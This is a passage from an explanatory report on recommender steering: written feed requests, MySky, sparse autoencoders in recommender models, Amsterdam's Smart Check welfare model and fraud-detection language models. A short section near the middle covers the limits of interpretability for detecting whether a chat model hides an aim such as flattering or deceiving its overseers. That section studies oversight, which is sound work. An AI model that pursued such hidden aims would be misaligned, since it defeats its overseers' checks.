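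Carroll and colleagues also recruited 19 users of the film site Letterboxd. Each spent eight minutes with filters alone and eight with filters plus written requests. On seven-point scales, requests raised the rating for control from 4.4 to 5.4 and satisfaction from 4.9 to 5.7. The share of recommended films that people had already seen fell from 15% to 5%. Participants marked 16% of films as interesting with requests and 14% without. Carroll and colleagues conclude that engagement did not fall, but a study of 19 film enthusiasts could only have detected a large fall. Marking films as interesting in a short session also doesn't measure engagement over months.

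### MySky and Facebook's "Your Algorithm"

MySky, the Bluesky feed that Stray helped to build, turns part of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge into a product. Its constructiveness score builds on the same Jigsaw classifiers (Tech and Social Cohesion, *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed*, 2026). The score favours reasoning, personal experience and compassion, and penalises generalisation, scapegoating and moral outrage. Readers choose how much weight it gets relative to predicted engagement. Other sliders set how much of the feed comes from accounts they follow, posts those accounts liked, familiar authors and topics, and popular posts. Raising one source's share lowers the others. A "Why Am I Seeing This?" feature explains why a particular post appears.

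DiResta and Kramer reported in September 2026 that MySky had 60,000 daily users, which is a lot for a research project but tiny compared with Facebook. Its popularity shows that people will try a feed with visible settings, but not which slider settings they keep or whether the feed changes how they see their opponents. People who choose a constructive feed may have been less hostile to begin with, so we can't directly compare their attitudes with those of other Bluesky users.

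Meta now accepts written requests on a far larger scale. On 13 October 2026 it announced "Your Algorithm" for Facebook, which lets people describe what they want in their own words. Сизов (2026) reports in *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом* that Instagram had the feature first, for Reels in December 2025 and for Feed and Explore in June 2026. Facebook may also ask follow-up questions when someone marks a post as interesting or not. Meta says that a language model interprets the requests and that recommendations can change within the same session.

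### When a request and later behaviour disagree

Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness because a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing her content about the illness. She can now tell Facebook to stop, but Meta combines such instructions with its existing signals, so her later behavior may count against her request.

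The CTRL-Rec formula shows how that can happen. Suppose w is 0.6 and a reader has asked for local news and fewer disaster videos. A disaster video has a predicted engagement of 0.90 and doesn't match the request at all, so it scores 0.90. A story about the town council has a predicted engagement of 0.40 and a match of 0.90, so it scores 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.94 and comes first. The reader then watches a couple of disaster videos to the end, and the predicted engagement for the next one rises to 1.00. That video now ranks above the council story, although she hasn't withdrawn her request and nobody has changed its weight.

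An operator could avoid this by turning the request into a rule that removes disaster videos before scoring. But a strict rule makes classification errors more serious, since it might hide the local paper's flood warning. Behaviour is also sometimes a better guide to preferences than requests are. People ask for long history documentaries that they never watch, and Carroll and colleagues point out that users will state only a few of their preferences, so the system has to infer the rest.

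Trattner proposes that when a user pauses or removes a topic, the instruction should hold for its stated period whatever she watches, while "show less" could remain adjustable. This seems right, because it lets her decide how firmly to bind the system. TikTok, by contrast, says that its topic controls don't remove a subject entirely. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main ways users can influence recommendations, and requires the largest to offer an option without profiling, but neither rule specifies how long a request should last.

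Trattner also suggests a simple test of whether an excluded topic comes back before the agreed date. The CTRL-Rec study could not have found this problem, because eight minutes gives people's behaviour little time to drift from what they asked for.

### Whether companies have a reason to do it

An objection to everything in this section is that platforms earn money from attention, so they will reject any criterion that reduces it, however good the techniques become. Kramer's introduction to MySky offers some support. It recounts that Meta said for years that making its apps meaningfully safer would break them, then agreed to new settings for teenagers when it faced the attorneys general of almost every US state. If that account is right, a lack of engineering methods was not what held Meta back.

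Stray and colleagues think their experiment answers part of this. If every platform had already found the best trade-off between its own interests and society's, any change that reduced polarisation would also reduce use of the platform. Time on X went up instead. This is a counterexample for the two Jigsaw-based rankers, although nobody knows why it happened. The increase disappeared when the team excluded people who had used X for more than five minutes a week.

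Facebook's managers would read the same results differently. Participants averaged about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook in the browser, so losing 0.37 minutes is a fall of nearly 7%, far more than the 0.1% that counts as significant at Kuaishou. Time across the three platforms fell by about 2%. The evidence for that fall is weak (p < 0.1), but it casts some doubt on the summary's claim of less polarisation "without Reducing Engagement". The experiment measured minutes and reactions but not advertising revenue.

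The team expects a platform to achieve larger benefits than they did because it could also change phone feeds, less polarised users would share less polarising posts, and journalists and politicians would adapt to what the feed ranked highly. These predictions are sensible, but the experiment could not test them. The adaptation could also go wrong if people learned to write posts that the classifier scores well without becoming more constructive.

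The experiment refutes the claim that a less divisive feed must always lose users, but most of the objection remains, because a company still has to want lower polarisation enough to risk its main business measure. Meta's stated purpose for "Your Algorithm" is more relevant recommendations, which suits its business anyway. When people asked Stray whether a platform would adopt the rankers, his answer was to build one on Bluesky, whose open protocol lets outsiders supply feeds. MySky is a university research project, so it avoids the incentive problem but does not solve it for Facebook.

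### Who writes the criteria

Jigsaw's definitions, like a chat model's constitution, have the advantage of being public, so anyone can argue with them. The definition of moral outrage covers anger at people who seem to have violated the writer's ethical standards. A woman's post about how her employer cheated her would often fit. Tech and Social Cohesion says anger can be constructive, but her post's score still goes down unless its other qualities make up for it.

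Piccardi and colleagues chose criteria that they describe as threats to democracy whichever party is involved. Support for political violence clearly fits that description. Opposition to bipartisanship fits less clearly, since a voter may have good reasons to reject a particular compromise. Requiring a post to meet four of the eight criteria gives such a voter some protection. The researchers found no sign that the effects on readers differed by party, but a writer whose posts are moved down the feed might still object.

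The participants in these experiments did not help choose the values used to rank the feeds. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, academics judged the entries, Jigsaw partly funded the two rankers that used its classifiers, and ChatGPT and Claude generated the initial list of sources for one ranker. This is acceptable in an experiment with consenting adults, but a platform that chose values this way for a billion people would need more than its advisers' expertise to justify its authority to do so.

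Letting each user choose the criteria makes it clearer whose authority they rest on, but it changes what they can achieve. A user can set MySky's constructiveness slider to zero and ask for the most engaging posts, and the system will comply even if doing so makes him more hostile to his neighbours. In the terms of Jha and colleagues, user control helps with task reliability, with the user's instructions replacing the company's, but it doesn't guarantee a good effect on society.

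MySky's developers are considering a third option, letting communities supply part of the criterion. The divisions that matter in Philadelphia differ from those in Lagos or Karachi, so a single definition of bridging will not suit all three. Their longer-term idea is to find which groups in a community misunderstand each other and look for posts that members of each group respond well to. This would again use real ratings, which Diverse Approval replaced with a language model's guesses, but the developers would still have to decide which divisions to bridge.

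## Sparse autoencoders inside recommender models

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge reordered posts without changing the recommenders that had picked them. Other researchers have tried to adjust the recommenders themselves, using sparse autoencoders, which became popular in work on language models. They look for the part of a model's internal numbers that represents a concept such as science fiction or popularity, then increase or decrease it.

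### Rewriting an embedding as a few features

Most recommenders hold an embedding for each user and each item, a list of numbers learned from past clicks, ratings or purchases. For an embedding x, a common design of sparse autoencoder computes

z = W₁(x − b)

a = the K largest values of z, with all the others set to zero

x̂ = W₂a + b

W₁, W₂ and b are learned numbers. Each entry of z is a possible feature, and z is usually much longer than x. The last line rebuilds the embedding from the few features kept. Training reduces the error ‖x − x̂‖², the sum of the squared differences between the original and the copy. Other designs replace the fixed K with a penalty for large activations. Training does not use genre labels.

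Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, b is zero, and the autoencoder has learned three features: horror at (1, 0), westerns at (0, 1) and science fiction at (0.6, 0.8). A film's embedding is (1.2, 1.6). Multiplying its numbers by each feature's matching numbers and adding the results gives 1.2 for horror, 1.6 for westerns and 0.72 + 1.28 = 2.0 for science fiction. With K = 1, the autoencoder keeps only science fiction, and 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds the embedding exactly. Keeping westerns instead would rebuild it as (0, 1.6), a squared error of 1.44.

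An engineer who looked only at the film's first number, 1.2, could not tell whether it came from horror or science fiction. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, explain why this mixing should be normal. If a user's embedding is the average of the embeddings of what she chose, then

u ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

where each d is the typical embedding for one habit and each w is that habit's share of her behaviour. A viewer who watches 70% science fiction and 30% horror ends up near (0.72, 0.56), and both habits contribute to the first number. Habits have to share numbers when there are more habits than numbers. They also overlap when they resemble each other, as "coffee connoisseur" and "home barista" do.

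The formula is only approximate for transformers, so Kozaczuk and colleagues at Amazon ran a test with known answers. They invented 100,000 shoppers, assigned each a few of 75 habits, had a language model write their purchase histories, and trained a transformer recommender on those histories. The autoencoder found directions close to 73 of the 75 habits. It was worse at estimating how much of each habit a shopper had, scoring 0.58 compared with 0.78 for the best possible linear method. The shoppers were built to fit the theory, so the test shows that the method works when the theory holds.

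### Genre features in models that predict the next film

*Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early study covering three types of recommender and four public datasets. A language model proposed a name for each feature, and the team checked the name by using it to predict which new cases would activate the feature. Human experts gave the names an average relevance rating of 3.89 out of 4.

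Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues tested steering more thoroughly in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025). They trained two transformers, GPTRec and BERT4Rec, to predict the next film in the public MovieLens-20M dataset, and also tried GPTRec on music. For each genre, they picked the feature whose activation correlated best with it. In GPTRec, the correlation was 0.71 for horror and 0.64 for science fiction but only 0.29 for crime. The average was 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best individual activations in the original model. Some features matched groups with no genre label, such as *Star Wars* films or films from the 1980s.

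One user's recommendations were mostly action films and thrillers. When the team set the science-fiction feature to 2, several of the original films stayed and several science-fiction films were added. At 5, a value higher than almost any in the real data, every film on the list was science fiction, though many were still action films or thrillers. Another user's list was all science fiction. Setting the feature to 0 removed some of those films and setting it to −2 removed all of them, but the list still contained action, adventure and thriller films.

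The pattern held across the test users for all five genres the team steered in GPTRec. Settings between −2 and 2 mostly reduced accuracy by less than 10%, measured by how near the top of the list the user's actual next film appeared. Settings beyond 5 could reduce it much more. Even without steering, replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions lowered the accuracy score from 0.100 to 0.098.

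This autoencoder was not very sparse. On average, 102 of its 2,048 features were active at once, more than the 64 numbers in the activation it described. A stricter version used 29, but accuracy fell to 0.095.

BERT4Rec's best "Western" feature had a correlation of only 0.16, and raising that feature brought in many more war films while barely affecting westerns. The feature was mislabelled, which only the steering test made obvious. The researchers also trained an ordinary classifier on the genre labels and steered with that. It worked about as well overall, though better for children's films and worse for westerns. The autoencoder therefore adds little for genres that are already labelled and is more useful for concepts that nobody has thought to label.

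### One control, worked through

*From Knots to Knobs* (Spišák, Peška and colleagues, 2026) uses the features to control recommendations. The researchers, some of them at the Prague recommendation company Recombee, inserted autoencoders into two collaborative-filtering models, ELSA and MultVAE, which learn only from which users chose which items. They used MovieLens-25M and a large music dataset, and named the film features from tags that MovieLens users had written.

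To steer, they scale a user's active features so that they add up to 1, then mix in the chosen one:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α for the chosen feature

new value = (1 − α) × old value for every other feature

Suppose a user's musicals feature is at 0.20 and her children's feature is at 0.02. With α = 0.15, the musicals feature falls to 0.17 and the children's feature rises to 0.017 + 0.15 = 0.167. Her other features keep 85% of their former values.

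The paper shows the effect on a real list for a user who had watched 33 films. ELSA recommended classic Hollywood, musicals and film noir. At α = 0.15, the "Children" feature brought in *Toy Story* and the "David Lynch" feature brought in *Mulholland Drive*. "Love story" added *Titanic*, but it also promoted *The Sound of Music* and *Casablanca*, which fit both the request and the user's existing tastes, whereas a plain genre filter could not have taken those tastes into account.

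Before any steering, inserting the autoencoder with 32 active features into ELSA preserved 95% of the model's recall (the share of held-out films it recommends). A different training loss raised this to 97%. On MultVAE, steering failed completely when Spišák and colleagues chose the feature that best represented each tag, because many tags shared the same features. Choosing the feature most specific to each tag helped somewhat. They conclude that not all such models suit the method.

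A wider test steered each user's recommendations towards the theme that stood out most in films held back from that user's history. With mild steering, ELSA's lists stayed relevant and contained more of that theme. The test imitates a user who already knows what she is in the mood for, so it doesn't show that the system could pick the right control for her.

In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions*, Vančura and Alves (2026) trained ELSA to use sparse embeddings from the start instead of adding an autoencoder. The embeddings were up to ten times smaller with no loss of accuracy, and up to a hundred times smaller with a 2.5% loss. Each active number in an embedding also corresponds to a group of similar items, and a site could use these groups to fill the rows of its home page.

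### Single concepts, and a promotion for Bob Dylan

A recommender's score depends on a user and an item together, so an autoencoder can rebuild both embeddings fairly closely and still scramble the recommendations. Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, therefore added a second error to the training:

reconstruction loss = α‖e − ẽ‖² + β(ŷ − ỹ)²

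Here e is an embedding, ŷ is the recommender's original score for a user and an item, and ẽ and ỹ are their rebuilt versions. Raising β brought the rebuilt top-30 lists closer to the originals, but past a certain point the features became harder to interpret.

The team tested two standard recommenders, matrix factorisation and neural collaborative filtering, on film and music data. GPT-4.5 named each feature from the items that activated it most, and the team counted how many of those items carried the matching genre label. In matrix factorisation, all of the top 50 films for the comedy, horror and science-fiction features had the matching label, compared with 52% for the crime feature. This check doesn't measure how many films in a genre the feature misses. Klenitskiy and colleagues did measure this, and their crime feature was active on only 34% of crime films.

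In their main steering example, Arviv and colleagues raised one feature in Bob Dylan's representation, which moved him into the top 30 for listeners who mostly play metal, contemporary pop or electronic music and had shown no liking for him. They present this as targeted promotion and give no evidence that those listeners would welcome it. A record label can use the same control to gain an audience as easily as a user can use it to find something new, because nothing in the method favours the user.

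A feature can also have a convincing name but little effect on recommendations. In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) applied a nested autoencoder, whose first few features alone must roughly reconstruct the input, to a matrix-factorisation model of Amazon fashion purchases. A language model labelled the features, and the researchers picked six of the 50 as a "gender-sensitive axis" for women's fashion. Multiplying those six by 1.5 raised the share of women's products in 50 users' lists from 53% to 54%, and halving them lowered it to 52%. About 97% of each list stayed the same, which the researchers count as an advantage because the intervention is gentle. It may equally mean that these features carry little of the model's information about gender. Scaling six randomly chosen features for comparison would have helped to distinguish the two interpretations.

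### Popularity as a set of features

Recommenders tend to over-recommend items that are already popular. Arviv and colleagues found a "popularity" feature in each of their models, and Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, built a method called PopSteer to counteract such features. They fed SASRec, a transformer recommender, invented users who had chosen only popular items or only unpopular ones, and compared each feature's activation:

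d = (average for popular − average for unpopular) / typical spread

If a feature averages 3 for the first group and 1 for the second, with a spread of 1 in both, d is 2. PopSteer lowers features with a positive d and raises those with a negative d, making larger adjustments the further d is from zero.

The team compared this with adding random noise to the same number of features. The table shows their results on MovieLens-1M. The Gini index is 0 when the system recommends every film equally often, so a lower value is fairer to obscure films.

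| Features adjusted (of 4,096) | Accuracy, PopSteer | Accuracy, noise | Gini, PopSteer | Gini, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.749 | 0.749 |
| 1,024 | 0.117 | 0.112 | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| 2,048 | 0.117 | 0.113 | 0.732 | 0.738 |
| 3,072 | 0.114 | 0.110 | 0.702 | 0.737 |
| 4,096 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.668 | 0.739 |

Steering clearly beats noise in the last row, where every autoencoder feature is adjusted, but accuracy falls by about 5%. When only the 1,024 most lopsided features were adjusted, noise improved fairness slightly more than steering did, though it also reduced accuracy more. So popularity seems to be spread across much of the model, which fits poorly with the idea of finding the few parts responsible for a bias.

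A longer study, *From Insight to Intervention* (Ahmadov and Mansoury, 2026), added beer and restaurant reviews and a better control, which applied the same adjustments to randomly chosen features. On films, PopSteer got 55–57% of the catalogue recommended at least five times, compared with about 48% for the control. On the Yelp restaurant data the gap was only about two percentage points, and when the researchers steered only the most lopsided features, the control did slightly better. In all three datasets, the real users who most strongly activated the top "popular" feature had more mainstream histories than the typical user, which supports the feature's label.

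### What the features say about the objective

None of these experiments steered a deployed commercial system. *The Future is Sparse* (Kasalický, Spišák and colleagues, 2025) does describe a live test of a sparse autoencoder at Recombee, with about 8.5 million users per version. To save memory, the autoencoder replaced the 768 numbers for each item with 32 active features out of 4,096, which take a twelfth of the space. Click-through was 3.44% higher than with an older model, while the uncompressed embeddings raised it by 4.86%. The team did not name or adjust the features, so the only commercial result is about storage.

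Correctly naming every feature in a recommender would still not reveal its objective. A science-fiction feature describes films and the people who like them, which is useful whether the system is trained to maximise watch time or satisfaction. The objective is in the training reward and in the weights applied to the predictions afterwards. X's engineers, for example, set the weight given to predicted replies, so they already know it. Changing that weight can reorder a feed without altering the model that predicts replies, so an autoencoder would find the same features before and after.

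Sparse features describe an intermediate step between a model's input and its score. The adjustments that Google Maps learned for each road show more directly how an input changes the score, as do fraud models built to be readable, such as Amsterdam's.

That step can still show the owner something unexpected. Nobody designs a recommender to track who has just had a baby, but purchases reveal it. In public data from about 5,000 US shoppers, Kozaczuk and colleagues used the features to search for new parents and people who had moved house. These people were, on average, 5.3 times as common among the top matches as in the whole dataset, compared with 2.1 times for a search based on text summaries. An auditor could use this method to find out whether a system has learned something it should not use, and an engineer could then remove the feature. Kozaczuk and colleagues point out that the method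 also makes sensitive traits easier to infer for anyone who holds the embeddings and some users' histories. The auditor would still need to see what the system shows new parents, and what happens next, to learn whether it exploits them.

### The harder job in general models

Developers of chat models also know what reward they trained on, but they want to use interpretability to check whether the model has learned a different goal.

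A named feature doesn't establish that a language model has an aim, for the same reason it doesn't in a recommender. A language model needs some representation of flattery to understand a novel, so it can have a "flattery" feature without trying to flatter. Steering gives better evidence because it shows that the feature can change the output. But pushing a feature far beyond its normal range, as in the all-science-fiction list, shows only what the model can be made to do. Evidence of an aim would have to come from what the model does unprompted, across many different situations.

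It is also uncertain whether the features belong to the model at all. Kozaczuk and colleagues discuss two critical studies from 2026. Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders with random, frozen output directions can match fully trained ones on language models when there are many times more features than numbers in the activation. Cui and colleagues showed that autoencoders can fail to recover features known to be in a language model. In Kozaczuk and colleagues' own synthetic test, a partly frozen autoencoder kept up with the trained one only when there were far more features than numbers in the embedding. They did not repeat that comparison on real data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that "functional behavior does not guarantee feature reproducibility", meaning that an autoencoder can perform well without yielding the same features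 when retrained.

Recommender engineers can tolerate much of this. If war films show up under a "Western" feature, the engineer can see that the feature is wrong and try another one or use a classifier. A developer who searches a chat model and finds no feature for deceiving its overseers has no similar check, and can't tell whether the model lacks that aim or the autoencoder missed it.

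## Fraud detection: Amsterdam's welfare model and language models for payments

A welfare office that approves an application without investigating it may never learn whether the application was correct, whereas Kuaishou learns within minutes whether a viewer watched the video it recommended. These missing outcomes, called the selective labels problem, make a fraud model hard to train and even harder to test.

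### What 100 investigations leave unknown

Suppose a city receives 1,000 applications, investigates 100 and finds that 20 are wrongful. The true number of wrongful applications could be anything from 20 to 920. Caseworkers picked the 100 because they looked suspicious, so the rate among the other 900 is probably below 20%, but the city can't tell from its records how far below.

Suppose that 100 of the applicants have several addresses on file and 900 have one. Caseworkers investigated 80 people in the first group and found 16 wrongful applications. They investigated 20 in the second group and found 4. The rate is 20% in both groups, so a model trained on the investigated cases learns that addresses don't matter. If an engineer adds the 900 uninvestigated applications and counts them as correct, the rates become 16% and 0.4%, and the model learns that several addresses make an application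 36 times as risky. She can't trust either result. The 20 investigated people with one address probably attracted attention for some other reason, and the 0.4% mostly reflects how rarely caseworkers looked.

Statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples usually assume that every kind of case had some chance of being sampled. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this assumption is rarely reasonable here, because staff never check the cases they find easy to dismiss. The model's confidence is no substitute for these corrections, since nobody can test it on those cases.

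Testing a new model on old records leaves the same gap. Suppose the new model also flags 100 applications, of which caseworkers had investigated 60 and found 15 wrongful. Nobody investigated the other 40, so the model may have flagged anywhere from 15 to 55 wrongful applications, which could be worse or much better than the caseworkers' 20. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem at a microlending company. Repayment records let him check whether a model was right to refuse loans that officers had granted, but he could not check the loans that the model would have granted and the officers had refused.

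A randomised trial removes part of the uncertainty. D'Amour explains the simple logic behind a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues. Suppose a city randomly splits 2,000 applications between caseworkers who see a model's advice and those who don't, and the first group finds 30 wrongful applications and the second 20. The two halves should contain about the same number of wrongful applications, so the first group also missed about ten fewer, whatever the total is. For a model that would act alone, past decisions give only a range of possible answers. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also reaches only partial answers when staff saw something missing from the records.

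To estimate how much fraud it misses, an agency has to check some people at random. If the city investigates 90 of the 900 and finds 3 wrongful applications, it can estimate that there are about 30 in the whole group. Adding the 20 that caseworkers caught gives a total of about 50, so caseworkers caught about 40%. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 85 missed cases, and the city has to investigate 87 people who did nothing wrong. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) describes how the US tax authority runs random audits to estimate unpaid tax, separately from the targeted audits that bring in money. Critics object that random audits burden people who comply.

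### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019, to replace the caseworker who first reads a welfare application and decides whether to send it to investigators. Officials knew the risks. A national algorithm had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents who received childcare benefits, and Michigan's unemployment system had falsely accused 40,000 people.

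Smart Check could not reject anyone, but an investigation is serious in itself because investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the purpose was to keep people out of debt, since recipients must repay any money they were not entitled to. The city predicted that Smart Check would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

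The model used 15 features, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that gives each feature its own contribution and adds the contributions up. With invented numbers, an applicant might get +0.5 for an earlier benefit claim, −0.3 for her assets and +0.2 for having three addresses. The total of 0.4 becomes a risk score through the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula:

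1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)) = 0.60

Smart Check flagged scores above 0.56, so it would flag her. Without the 0.2 for addresses, her score would be 0.55 and it would not flag her. An official could therefore see exactly which facts led to the flag. Some fraud models don't allow this. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, an advisory committee for the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit judged XGBoost, another boosting method, too complex to explain to the people it selects for welfare checks.

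However, the contributions came from records of 3,400 past investigations, and such records have gaps. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a method note by journalists who tested the model, reports that investigators had labelled over half of the training cases "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label depended on the judgement of whoever applied it.

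### The council that said no

Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, the consulting firm Deloitte and others, who approved the plan. It also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. The council's objections led the city to use fewer features and drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

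The city went ahead with the model. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) later credited the council with "valuable input". The changes to the features support that description, but the council had no power over whether the city built the model at all, which was the question it cared about most.

The disagreement is probably not unique to Amsterdam. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) reports surveys in which more than 3,200 people in the US and UK chose between a slow decision by a human and a faster one by AI with more wrongful rejections. Benefit recipients were more reluctant to accept the AI. Other people overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A developer who asks the general public, or guesses what recipients want, is therefore likely to misjudge recipients' views.

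### Four ways to measure a wrongful flag

Before Smart Check went live, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

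"Wrongly flag" can mean several things. Lighthouse Reports give these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

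The first three rows show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last shows a bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more often mistaken. The city chose the second measure, the false positive share, because it wanted groups to bear the burden of needless investigations equally.

The figures also imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others in these data needed investigating. When groups differ like this, no imperfect model can equalise the last two measures and also catch the same share of faulty applications in each group. Adjusting a model to reduce bias on one definition usually increases it on another, as it did here. Lighthouse Reports say that reducing bias always involves this trade-off, which is too strong, because a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once.

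The city's adjustment was to reweight the training data. In a common version of this technique, each combination of group and label gets the weight

weight = expected number if group and label were unrelated / actual number

For example, a dataset might contain 60 Western and 40 non-Western applicants, with 24 investigation-worthy cases in each group. At the overall rate of 48%, the groups would have 28.8 and 19.2 such cases, so the Western cases get a weight of 28.8/24 = 1.2 and the non-Western ones 19.2/24 = 0.8. Cases that needed no investigation get weights of 0.87 and 1.3, respectively. Both groups then have a rate of 48% in the weighted data, so the model is less likely to treat features linked to nationality as signs of error.

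After reweighting, the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished, and accuracy improved by 20% in internal tests. But the gap in the last row of the table grew, as did one the city had not examined, between full-time parents and other applicants. The city told the public in its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did.

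### The live pilot

In 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real investigations. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and the share of investigations that found a problem barely changed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others to be. The model's biases had reversed and now ran in the same direction as those of the caseworkers it was meant to improve on.

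In November the alderman in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Its manager had wanted another year to refine the model, but could not say for certain that it did not discriminate. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, although the city's own analysis had shown that they were biased too. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias.

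The city could have predicted some of this with a simple calculation. About half the cases in the training data warranted investigation, so a score of 0.56 meant odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27 to 1. If the true rate among new applications was 7%, the odds fall to 1.27 × 7/93, or 0.096 to 1, which is a probability of about 9%. An applicant would have needed a score of about 0.93 to be more likely than not to need investigating. The calculation is rough because the 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged, but it shows why the threshold was far too low. Lighthouse Reports reaches the same conclusion from the results and says that the city could easily have raised the threshold.

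The reversed biases are harder to explain. The correction may have fitted the earlier applications too closely. A second trial on new applications, again without consequences for applicants, would have tested this before anyone faced an investigation. The reversal may also have been due to chance. If 14% of 800 men and 17.1% of 800 women were wrongly flagged, a 22% relative difference, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from slightly below zero to nearly 7 percentage points. The real numbers may differ, but with so few applications the pilot was weak evidence about any single group, and the apparent success of the reweighting may have been equally unreliable.

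In the trial run before the pilot, experts examined everyone the model flagged, so they could also check people whom caseworkers had let through, like the unknown 40 in the example. Tests on historical records can't do this. The trial run still could not count the errors that both the model and the caseworkers missed, and neither could the pilot, unless staff happened to notice them later.

The city needed live use to learn whether investigators trusted the flags too much, how they coped with the extra cases, and what happened to applicants, but the pilot's design limited what it could learn about these questions. According to Lighthouse Reports, Smart Check fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two side by side. According to the Pulitzer Center, however, a human also reviewed each application. Randomly assigning half the applications to caseworkers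 would have provided the comparison. Amsterdam had to decide after measuring bias in one short period, whereas a court settlement later put Meta's housing adverts under continuous measurement.

### Language models that write their reasons

Smart Check's explanations were numerical, but some companies now use language models that read an order, write out what looks suspicious and then give a verdict. They train these models using reinforcement learning, with rewards based mainly on known outcomes. This is closer to training chat models on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer, than to RLHF.

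Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection*, trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on orders from a Chinese payment company, with fraud labels from the banks that issued the cards. The training set had 4,900 orders from 2023, about half of them fraudulent, and the test set had 5,000 orders from 2024, 9.6% of them fraudulent. For each order, the model writes several answers. An answer earns a reward for the right verdict and a smaller one, two fifths the size, for putting its reasons and verdict in the right format. As in Kuaishou's GRPO, training favours answers that score above the average for that order.

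The table shows precision (the share of flagged orders that were fraudulent), recall (the share of fraud caught) and F1, which combines the two and is high only when both are high. The first row is a calculation for comparison.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every order | 9.6% | 100% | 0.175 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 30.8% | 0.150 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 10.2% | 84.4% | 0.181 |
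| Qwen3-4B after training | 30.8% | 43.1% | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 31.2% | 42.5% | 0.360 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 27.8% | 46.0% | 0.347 |

Training clearly helped. The trained 8B model caught 204 of the 480 frauds and wrongly flagged about 450 legitimate orders. But the general models were a weak comparison, since flagging every order would have matched or beaten most of them on F1, and newer general models might do better. Lin and colleagues write that gradient boosting, the family of methods that includes Smart Check's, achieves "remarkable success" in production, but they did not run it on these orders. The study therefore doesn't show whether a language model is better than what payment companies already use.

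ByteDance has put such a model into use. *Traceable LLM Reasoning for Fake-Order Fraud Detection* (You, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepScrub, which looks for orders that merchants or influencers fake to inflate their figures. The test data excluded the hardest cases. The company had already caught the fraudulent orders, and the team chose honest orders from low-risk types, such as expensive appliances and purchases by long-standing customers, and removed any that resembled fraud. DeepScrub's average F1 was 0.853, compared with 0.826 for the best of the other language models. Again, the comparison included no conventional fraud model. Without reinforcement learning, DeepScrub scored 0.830, so most of its performance came from ordinary training on examples.

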